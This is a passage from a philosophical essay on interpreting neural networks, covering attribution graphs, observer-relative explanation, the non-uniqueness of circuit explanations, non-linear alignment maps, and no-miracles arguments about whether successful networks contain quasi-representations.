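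The researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing activations in the original model. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step rather than simply associating Dallas with Austin.

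The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so published examples like this one are not typical. They also acknowledged that a graph is uninformative where unexplained error terms contribute much of the output, and that the graphs don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are copied. They added that the replacement model may reach the same result as the original by a different route.

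These limits call for different responses. An error term is an omission of known size, and researchers can report how much of the output depends on it. Fixing the attention patterns is an idealization that does no harm when researchers ask how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but it leaves a graph that can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" at all. If the original model reaches the same result by a different route, the graph is false, and only experiments on that model can reveal this. Sullivan's last question, about what the audience understands, also applies, because someone looking at a neat diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin can't tell how much of the output passed through error terms unless the researchers print that figure beside it.

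## What in an explanation depends on the observer

Explanations of networks depend on many choices by the people who give them. For example, the people who draw an attribution graph decide which arrows to leave out, and its readers may need different arrows. A feature of an explanation is observer-relative if it depends at least partly on the choices or interests of the person describing the network. Everyone agrees that explainers choose which question to answer, but people disagree about whether the right answer also depends on the explainer, and whether there is any fact about what a network computes before somebody interprets it.

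### Five choices

Someone who wants to explain why network A outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) has to make at least five choices. Here are two options for each:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Why 1 and not 0? Because at least one input is on | Why 1 and not 2? Because $h_2$ takes away the excess |
| Vocabulary | $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1 | Both doors of the shop are open, so the alarm rings |
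| Level of detail | The network cuts off the sum of its inputs at 1 | A list of every multiplication and addition |
| Baseline | From (0, 0), each input accounts for 0.5 | From (1, 0), there is no difference to share out |
| Standard of success | A listener can predict the four rows of OR | A listener can predict what happens if somebody changes $h_2$ |

All the answers in the table are true, so people who choose differently don't contradict each other.

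The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation around such choices in *The Scientific Image* (1980). For him an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that somebody wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. People rarely state $X$ and $R$, so listeners infer them from the context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than somebody else ate it, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit.

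The facts still limit which questions have answers. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question arises only if its topic is true and every alternative to it is false. The question of why A outputs 0 rather than 1 for (1, 1) has no answer, because A does not output 0 for that input.

But van Fraassen put no limit on the relevance relation $R$. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this lets almost anything explain anything. If $R$ is astrological influence, a true statement about the planets explains why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did. This seems to call for a restriction on what counts as relevant. For networks, an obvious candidate is that a reason must make a difference when somebody intervenes.

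Suppose an engineer asks why the output for (1, 1) is 1 and not 2, and a colleague answers that the second hidden unit subtracts 1. In network A, setting that unit to 0 changes the output from 1 to 2, so the answer is right. In network B, the unit is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing and the same answer is wrong. The engineer's interests determined the question and what would count as a reason, but not the result of either test. An explanation can therefore be relative to an observer without being arbitrary.

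### What people prefer to hear

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. They tend to pick out one or two causes, often the unusual ones, and don't expect a full list. They generally find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also a conversation, in which a good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows.

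Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that classifies small animals. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. A user who asked why the label was not "octopus" would need a different answer.

These findings are about the explanations people ask for and accept, which are not always accurate. Suppose network A controls the alarm in the shop, and both doors are open. Someone who finds an open back door unusual may accept "the alarm is ringing because the back door is open". But if she closes the back door, the alarm will keep ringing. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them. Miller's review is a good guide for choosing which true explanation to give someone, but researchers need other evidence to find out which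 explanations are true.

### What a court requires

Sometimes the law dictates part of the choice. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her credit as insufficient (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the dispute over what that means reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as Case C-203/22.

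The court ruled in February 2025 that an explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" clearly enough for people to understand which of their data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but the court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might help.

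The judgment thus sets a standard for explanations that depends on who receives them. A complete list of a network's calculations would fail this standard for nearly everyone, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept such a list as a valid explanation. The company must also describe the procedure it actually applied, so a reason that played no part in the refusal would not be enough, even if it convinced the customer or would have justified the refusal.

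### Stones that compute

The choices described so far do not change the computation itself. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the more radical possibility that observers also decide what a physical object computes.

Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. He chooses the labels for the object's states after the fact. For example, a stone warming in the sun might measure 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 °C in three successive seconds. If we label 20.0 "the inputs are (1, 1)", 20.1 "the hidden activations are (2, 1)" and 20.2 "the output is 1", the stone has gone through the same states as network A, in the same order. If we relabel 20.1 as "the hidden activations are (1, 0)", it has run network B instead.

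Searle made a similar claim in a 1990 lecture. He said the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that physics contains no zeros and ones, and that an object computes something only relative to a person who treats its states as symbols.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also correctly describe what *would* have happened under other conditions. A computer running network A would have gone through other states if the input had been (0, 0), and our labels for the stone don't cover that case. Chalmers found that this condition isn't enough, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton that takes no inputs, so he also required separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. We can set $h_2$ to 0 in a computer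 and see the output rise to 2, but the stone has no part that we could set to 0.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could avoid the conclusion that a wall runs the word processor WordStar. He still held that somebody has to decide which physical states count as which symbols, and he had a point. Suppose a chip computes OR when a high voltage means 1 and a low voltage means 0. If we swap the two meanings, the same chip computes AND, and no measurement could establish which meaning is correct. But this leaves very little room for choice, because once the engineers have agreed on what the voltages mean, whether the chip computes OR is a matter of fact.

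Daniel Dennett offered a different test in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern in data is real if people can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains some errors. The labels on the stone fail this test because we can write them only after working out the states of network A, and they give no information about the fourth second. The formula for A passes because one line predicts the output for every input.

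Under Dennett's test, two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many errors and the other complicated with few, and both can be real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about networks. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

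### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

Engineers have settled what the voltages in a computer mean, so nobody seriously doubts which numbers a network computes. People do disagree about which algorithm the network carries out by computing them, and observers have much more freedom in how they interpret this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criteria used in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model for which the data allow only one setting of the parameters.

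Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each, a network small enough for a computer to try every possibility. They then followed the two usual strategies for explaining a network.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers ran every possible part of a network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

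The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Researchers test a match with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, but replace the activations that are supposed to hold a variable with those from another input. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether its output agrees with the network's. The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

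Network A shows how one network can fit several accounts. Let's count any output above 0.5 as "on" and read the hidden units as logic gates:

- In the copying account, $h_1$ reports whether at least one input is on, and the output unit copies it.
- In the sorting account, $h_1$ reports whether exactly one input is on (an activation of 1 means yes, 0 or 2 means no), $h_2$ reports whether both are on, and the output is on if either unit says yes.

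Both accounts fit all the activations in the four rows of OR, but they can't both be right about what $h_1$ does. Interventions reveal problems with each:

| Intervention | Output of A | Copying account predicts | Sorting account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, input (1, 1) | 1 (on) | On | On |
| Set $h_2$ to 0, input (1, 1) | 2 (on) | On | Off |
| Set $h_2$ to 1, input (1, 0) | 0 (off) | On | On |

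The numerical account, in which $h_1$ adds the inputs and the output unit subtracts $h_2$, predicts 1, 2 and 0, all correctly. Méloux and colleagues checked their 45,543 readings against activations, and some of them would probably fail tests like these. But the 159 perfect matches had already passed interventions, so interventions don't always narrow the accounts to one.

The number 85 also makes the disagreement look worse than it is. The 85 circuits include the whole network, so some contain others and may differ from them only by a harmless extra unit. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not yield a single explanation either.

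The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The larger counts leave out many circuits that would have taken too long to check. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

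Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. The most realistic network that Méloux and colleagues studied distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that larger models may behave differently, but argue that somebody would have to show why.

This variety arises because the criteria are too weak to narrow the circuits down to one, and it has little to do with observers in the ordinary sense. Anyone who runs the same search on the same network will find the same 85 circuits, whatever their interests.

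### Matching any algorithm to any network

A network can be divided into circuits made of whole units, but researchers often assume that a variable is spread over many units. They look for it with an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They change one of the new variables, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes.

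Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is an alignment map that matches them perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs (all texts of finite length, for example);
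- different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units in the right order to hold the steps of the algorithm.

The proof is easier to believe given how much such a map can compute. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them. It can then compute whatever the algorithm would compute at that point, and return activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. The algorithm is then in the map, much as the computation of OR was in our labels for the stone.

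Our two small networks don't meet the second condition. Network A has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map, however complicated, can recover $x_1$ from its hidden layer. In B, $g_1$ records $x_1$. An algorithm that first checks $x_1$ to determine whether to read $x_2$ could therefore match B but not A. Large networks lose less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden activations, if we ignore rounding.

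They also tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. One experiment used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With non-linear maps, the match was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the match was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

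In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way (both equal, or both unequal). Non-linear maps were over 80% accurate before the network had learned anything. But for one algorithm, which simply stores the first item, every kind of map stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their maps weren't powerful enough for this algorithm. So the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it with a reasonable amount of computing.

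### Ways to narrow the field

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the experiment with names gave sensible results, with the match improving as the model learned the task. However, researchers have found some variables that networks seem to store non-linearly, and linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without a restriction on the maps, researchers can find whatever they like in a network.

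Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no method can avoid such assumptions. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that the network combines its features linearly and that only a few are active at a time, though she may feel that her results come from the data alone. Even choosing between two autoencoder designs involves an assumption about whether a weakly active feature can matter.

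A less restrictive remedy is to penalize complexity, so that a complicated map is preferred only if it matches the network much better than a simple one. Researchers considered this years ago for probes, which are small models trained to read information out of activations, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. They never agreed on how large the penalty should be.

Testing on new cases is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it no longer matched the model. A map that captured how the model tracks names in general should have worked on the new names too. But success on new cases isn't decisive, because their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and these maps also fitted models with random weights. The new cases must differ from the old ones in a way that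 the proposed algorithm can handle but a memorized list can't.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the states of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving out any part. They also mention a framework from neuroscience in which an explanation has to pass several independent kinds of test. Alternatively, researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that help them predict and control a network. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. Having several explanations that work equally well may be fine for someone who wants to steer a model, but it might be a problem for someone who wants to know whether the model is lying.

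### Comparing networks without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing between descriptions by asking whether two networks have the same interpretation without specifying what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the networks have the same interpretation, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is close to 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is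 always closer.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count, and each algorithm had 100 variants. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Two different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the measure also detected broad similarities between algorithms.

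They then compared language models on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and only 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. But two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

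The method makes interpretation depend less on the observer but doesn't remove that dependence. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had found, and Méloux and colleagues have shown that circuits may not be unique. Using linear similarity also assumes something about how networks store information. Sun and Toneva add that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that doing without one leads to absurd results. Network A and the network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2))$ both limit the sum of their inputs to between 0 and 1, so they share an interpretation at that level of description, but not at the level of single units.

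Networks A and B are easier to tell apart. Each network's hidden layer produces the same activations for two inputs that the other's keeps separate, so no function can turn A's activations into B's or B's into A's. We can therefore tell that the networks work differently before describing how either one works.

### Extracting explanations or producing them

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network which has learned to generalize already contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation and define it as the ideal explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step. They also say that the best explanation is "interpreter-relative", because it depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do. The two claims are compatible because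 different people can need different explanations of the same learned structures.

Their main argument for the ur-explanation adapts one that Putnam gave for science:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond at least roughly to structures in the world.
3. So those structures probably do correspond to something, and researchers can try to extract them.

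The argument gives a reason to expect some structure in networks that generalize, but it doesn't show that the structure is about the world or that only one description captures it. Success is also weak evidence about which structure a network has, since A and B both get every row of OR right with different hidden variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue separately that the ur-explanation is unique. This is plausible for A if the ur-explanation is just the activations and the formulas that produce them. To use larger units, such as "the excess over 1", we have to choose how to group things, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several groupings can pass the same tests.

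Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) argue in *Emergent, not Immanent* that an explanation emerges from a model, a tool, a person and a context, none of which can be removed, rather than waiting inside the network. Each tool also makes some things visible and hides others. They follow Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who holds that observers, instruments and the things they observe take shape together in the act of observing. Barad draws on quantum physics, where the same light can behave like a wave or like particles, depending on the experiment. As support, Morreale and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues' finding that a single network can have several incompatible explanations.

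Morreale and colleagues' best evidence comes from a published attribution graph in which researchers had grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues noticed that some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. The label came from the researchers who drew the graph and the prompt they were studying, and a different prompt might well have led them to a different label.

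This example also counts against the stronger parts of their view. We can say the label fits badly only because the features respond to air conditioners whatever anybody calls them. In Morreale and colleagues' own formula, an explanation depends on the model, the tool, the person and the context, but it can still have a definite value once all four are given. A researcher who accepts Barad's philosophy and one who doesn't will both see A's output change to 2 and B's stay at 1 when they set $h_2$ to 0.

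Morreale and colleagues are more persuasive about responsibility. A company that chooses the tool, the baseline and the vocabulary also determines what customers can find out and complain about, so it can't excuse itself by saying it only reported what was in the model. They propose interfaces that display these choices and let people change them. In their example, a developer who wants to know what a music generator has learned about "sacred" music replaces "sacred" with "religious" in the prompt, or leaves out recordings from one region, and compares the results. She might discover that the model associates sacredness with organs and choirs only because of where its training music came from. Morreale and colleagues have not built this interface or tested it on users, so it is unclear whether seeing several explanations side by side would help people or, as Sullivan fears, confuse them.

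## Quasi-representation, inside the network and in explanations of it

When researchers label a group of features "Michael Jordan", they suggest that these features stand for the basketball player. The features might not stand for him even if they responded to nobody else, because one thing can correspond to another without standing for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call activations representations if they correspond to entities in the world. Many philosophers also require aboutness, the relation by which one thing is about another, as a map is about a city. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI’s successes*, use the term "quasi-representations" for "entities that would count as representations if they embodied aboutness relations".

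### Putnam's ant

Hilary Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling across sand and leaving a trail that, by chance, looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people, after a little reflection, would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill. The ant has never seen him or a picture of him, and it didn't mean to draw anything.

The example helps to separate four relations:

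- Correlation: when one thing changes, the other tends to change too. The trail and Churchill are not connected in this way, and the trail would have looked the same if he had been thin and bearded.
- Structural similarity: the parts of one thing are arranged like the parts of the other. The trail has this relation to Churchill's face.
- Use by a system: something relies on the match to do a job. The ant does not. If it followed its trail home, it would be using the trail as a path, and a trail that looked like nobody would work just as well.
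- Aboutness: one thing is about the other. If Putnam is right, the trail is not about Churchill.

Aboutness makes mistakes possible. If a cartoonist tries to draw Churchill and the result looks like somebody else, it is still a drawing of Churchill, just a bad one. The ant's trail can't be a bad drawing of anyone. Aboutness doesn't require similarity, since the name "Churchill" refers to the man but looks nothing like him.

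The philosopher Ronald Giere gave two reasons why similarity isn't enough for representation in science. Any two things are similar in some respect, so somebody has to specify which similarities matter. Similarity also runs in both directions, while representation usually doesn't. Churchill's face resembles the trail as much as the trail resembles his face, but nobody thinks his face represents the trail. Giere concluded that a model represents something partly because scientists intend it to. On this view, if a museum prints a photograph of the trail on a poster for a Churchill exhibition, the photograph represents Churchill, even though the trail itself hasn't changed.

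Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, also reject resemblance as an account of how scientific models represent. They are dissatisfied too with inferentialism, which explains representation by the inferences people can draw from a model about its target. On their own account, DEKI, a model denotes a target and displays properties, which a key translates into other properties that the user ascribes to the target. On a map, for example, the key converts centimetres on paper into kilometres on the ground.

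Users are harder to find inside a brain, because nobody reads its neurons. Philosophers of mind have therefore tried to explain what a state is about by its causes, its structure, or the function it acquired through evolution or learning. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes the structural approach, on which something counts as a representation because it functions as an internal model of a distant system. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* presents a similar account as one set of sufficient conditions, so something that doesn't meet them might still represent in another way.

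Suppose network A controls the shop's alarm again, with a sensor on each door. The activation of $h_1$ equals the number of open doors, which is 0, 1 or 2. It correlates with that number and has the same structure, since each further open door adds one. The network also uses this activation, since setting $h_1$ to 0 when both doors are open changes the output.

Now somebody moves the two sensors from the doors to two windows. The weights stay the same, but $h_1$ now matches the number of open windows. The weights therefore don't determine whether $h_1$ is about doors or windows. The shopkeeper might decide this under a theory based on users, while under a theory based on function it would depend on what the network was built or trained to do.

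| | Correlation | Structural similarity | Use by a system | Aboutness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ant's trail and Churchill | No | Yes | No | No |
| The museum's poster and Churchill | No | Yes | Yes, by the museum | Yes |
| A tree's rings and its age | Yes | Yes | Not by the tree | Not before a forester counts them |
| $h_1$ and the number of open doors | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the network | Depends on the theory |

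### The argument from predictive success

The argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrowed from Putnam is known as the "no miracles" argument, because it holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In 2024 Rowbottom, William Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted this argument to AI systems that scientists use to make predictions. Let $S$ mean that such a system is empirically successful, and $R$ that it accurately represents whatever its task is concerned with. $F$ states what share of these systems succeed. The argument is then:

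1. $P(S \mid R, F)$ is high.
2. $P(S \mid \neg R, F)$ is low.
3. Therefore, $P(R \mid S, F)$ is high.

Without $F$, the argument would commit the base rate fallacy. Suppose that only 1% of systems are accurate, and that 90% of accurate systems succeed but only 10% of inaccurate ones do. Out of 1,000 systems, 9 accurate ones and 99 inaccurate ones would succeed, so only about 8% of the successful systems would be accurate.

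Nobody can simply count the accurate systems, but we can count the successful ones and work backwards. If 30% of all systems succeed, the share of accurate systems is

$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{0.3 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.25$$

and the probability that a successful system is accurate is

$$P(R \mid S, F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.3} = 0.75$$

Of the 1,000 systems, 250 are accurate, and 225 of these succeed, as do 75 of the other 750. The 2024 paper gives these figures for scientific theories, but the calculation for AI systems has the same form.

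These figures are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of inaccurate systems succeed. If 25% of them did, the same calculation would give 23% instead of 75%. The result also depends on which systems we count, because scientists tend to abandon systems that don't work. If leaving out the abandoned ones raised the success rate from 30% to 80%, the probability would rise from 75% to 98% without any system becoming more accurate.

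Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel claimed that the argument is as good as the one about scientific theories, so people should accept both or neither. They did not claim that the first argument is sound, so a sceptic can agree with them and reject both.

In the adapted argument, "accurately represents" replaces "is approximately true" because networks don't contain sentences that could be true. The argument also covers everything a system uses to make its predictions, because predictions rarely depend on a single theory. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846, he used Newton's law of gravitation, estimates of the planets' masses, and the Titius-Bode law, a rule about the spacing of the planets that is far from true in general. The example supports looking at a whole system instead of one theory, but it also shows that a false assumption can contribute to a successful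 prediction.

The 2024 paper's main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In an international competition, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. It seems implausible that a system would do this well if its internal hypotheses systematically violated the geometry of proteins.

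The 2024 paper distinguishes how AlphaFold 2's developers got a successful system, which training explains, from why the finished system succeeds, which is what its argument concerns. This distinction answers a possible objection that AlphaFold 2 succeeds simply because its developers trained it until it did. The paper uses a comparison from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. The selection procedures at Wimbledon explain why the finalists, whoever they are, are excellent players, but not what makes a particular finalist excellent. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 would predict equally well if it had appeared on a server by accident, with no training history.

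This reply works, but it makes it harder to conclude that AlphaFold 2 *represents* proteins. A system that appeared by accident would resemble the ant's trail. If aboutness depends on a history of training or on somebody's intentions, the accidental system would not be about proteins, even though its predictions would be just as good. It is then hard to see how good predictions alone could be evidence of aboutness.

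### What the 2026 version weakens

In their new argument, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel avoid this difficulty by concluding only that successful systems contain quasi-representations. The abstract of a talk on this argument, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, presents the concept as a response to doubts about the earlier version.

The new conclusion is much safer, as the figures above illustrate. Of the 300 successful systems, 225 had the right internal structure. If a philosopher convinces us that only 75 of these are about anything, the probability that a successful system represents its target falls from 75% to 25%. The probability that it contains a quasi-representation is still 75%, because the other 150 systems have everything representation requires except aboutness. The second premise also becomes easier to defend, since these 150 no longer count as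 successful systems that lack the property in question.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel claim that their new argument is more plausible than the old one because it is weaker, and that it has whatever force no-miracles reasoning has in ordinary science. They add that selective realists, who believe only some parts of a successful theory, can accept it, and so can anti-realists, because quasi-representation requires so little.

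They illustrate the argument with GraphCast, a weather forecasting network from Google DeepMind. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes conventional forecasting as taking observations of the atmosphere and solving differential equations to simulate what happens next. GraphCast instead learned from records of past weather. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat the best operational system on 90% of 1,380 targets in 2023 and produced a ten-day global forecast in less than a minute.

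A quasi-representation in GraphCast might be a pattern of activations that moves and strengthens as a storm does. If researchers shifted the pattern and the forecast storm shifted with it, they would have evidence that the network uses it. Accurate forecasts alone don't show whether the network uses such a pattern. Higgs (2026) asks whether what such models have learned makes physical sense or is merely "statistically convenient", and two models with equally good forecasts could differ in this respect.

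It is also uncertain what GraphCast's internal patterns might represent. GraphCast was trained on reanalysis data, which combine observations with a physical model to reconstruct past weather, so its internal patterns might match some tendencies of that physical model as well as the atmosphere. Comparing the forecasts with measurements from weather stations would help to distinguish the two.

### Too little or too much

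Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charges that it is underspecified and trivial. Both charges are easy to make using the ant example. If the ant's trail were about Churchill, it would be a picture of him, so by the definition it is already a quasi-representation of him.

The problem gets worse because people can freely make one thing stand for another. A general at dinner may use a salt cellar to represent a regiment. If representation requires only that people agree to use one thing for another, then every salt cellar is a quasi-representation of every regiment. So which things the term excludes depends on what representation requires besides aboutness, and philosophers disagree about that.

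A network might meet a loose definition of quasi-representation just by giving correct outputs. Networks A and B both give the right output for the shop's alarm, so each contains something that matches whether a door is open, namely its output. If this counts as a quasi-representation, the argument is sound, but we learn nothing from it that we didn't already know from testing.

A more informative claim would be that a successful network quasi-represents the *number* of open doors. This is true of A, where $h_1$ equals that number, but not of B, whose hidden activations are (1, 0) both when only the front door is open and when both doors are. Both networks are correct on all four inputs, so we can't infer from their success whether either one quasi-represents the number.

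We could make the notion stricter by requiring structural similarity and use by the network, as in the table above. The ant's trail and the salt cellar would then fail, while $h_1$ in network A would pass. But researchers would have to look inside a network to find out whether it meets the stricter standard, and predictive success alone would no longer be enough to support the argument.

### Whether the successes are surprising enough

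The no-miracles argument traditionally relies on novel predictions, because fitting a theory to known facts, which philosophers call accommodation, is much less impressive. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that networks hardly ever make such predictions. They think most successes of machine learning are closer to accommodation, even when the input is new.

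Pizzochero and Ratti trained an image classifier to find breast cancer metastases in small pictures of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on new pictures from that hospital and from another hospital, which had prepared and stained its tissue differently. The network gave a randomly chosen picture with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without it 98% of the time for the first hospital and 94% for the second. Guessing would give 50%. The network had therefore learned something about cancer that did not depend on one hospital's stains.

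They then scored each new input from 0 to 1 for its distance from the most similar training inputs. A correct output for a distant input would be more like a genuine prediction. When they compared each picture from the second hospital with its ten nearest training pictures, the median score was only 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for incorrect ones. The network was thus more likely to fail on the more distant pictures, where success would have been more impressive, and it also tended to be less confident about them.

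Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters that fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They used 300 proteins from database entries created about five years after the model's training data ended. The median score for correct outputs was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They conclude that these successes, too, mostly depend on patterns that training had selected the model to capture.

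But a low score can have another cause. For ESM-2, they measured distance between the model's own activations, so two very different proteins will be close together if the model has learned to treat them alike. In our small networks, suppose that (0, 1) was in the training data, (1, 0) is new, and we measure distance by the angle between hidden activations. In network A, both inputs produce the activations (1, 0), so the distance is 0. In B, the activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are at right angles, so the distance is 1. The new input is equally unfamiliar in both cases, and both networks get it right. A's success looks like accommodation only because A treats the doors as interchangeable, which they are in this task.

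The hospital results are also consistent with the claim that the network quasi-represents metastases. The median scores for correct outputs were almost the same at both hospitals, although the second used different stains. A network that had learned what matters about metastases and ignored the stains would produce this result.

Pizzochero and Ratti pose a dilemma for defenders of the no-miracles argument. If success requires novel predictions in the strict sense, networks almost never succeed. If it requires only correct outputs under changed conditions, these outputs are mostly accommodations, which are no miracle because they result from how the model was selected in training. We can answer the last point with Leplin's Wimbledon comparison. Training explains why the researchers have a model that works at the first hospital, but not why the same model works at the second. To explain that,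 we have to say what the two sets of pictures have in common and how the network detects it. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves explain the result by patterns that the hospitals share.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel are more convincing about ordinary test data. They assume that correct outputs on the training data don't count as empirical success, but a new picture from the same hospital may be nearly as easy. A network that relied only on that hospital's procedures could get it right. Success on such pictures is therefore weak evidence that the network has captured anything about cancer, while success at a hospital with different stains is much better evidence.

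### Whether scientists can use a network as a representation

Asking whether a network represents the world can mean asking whether something inside it stands for part of the world, or whether scientists can use the whole network as a model of the world. The no-miracles arguments address the first question, while most of their critics are more concerned with the second.

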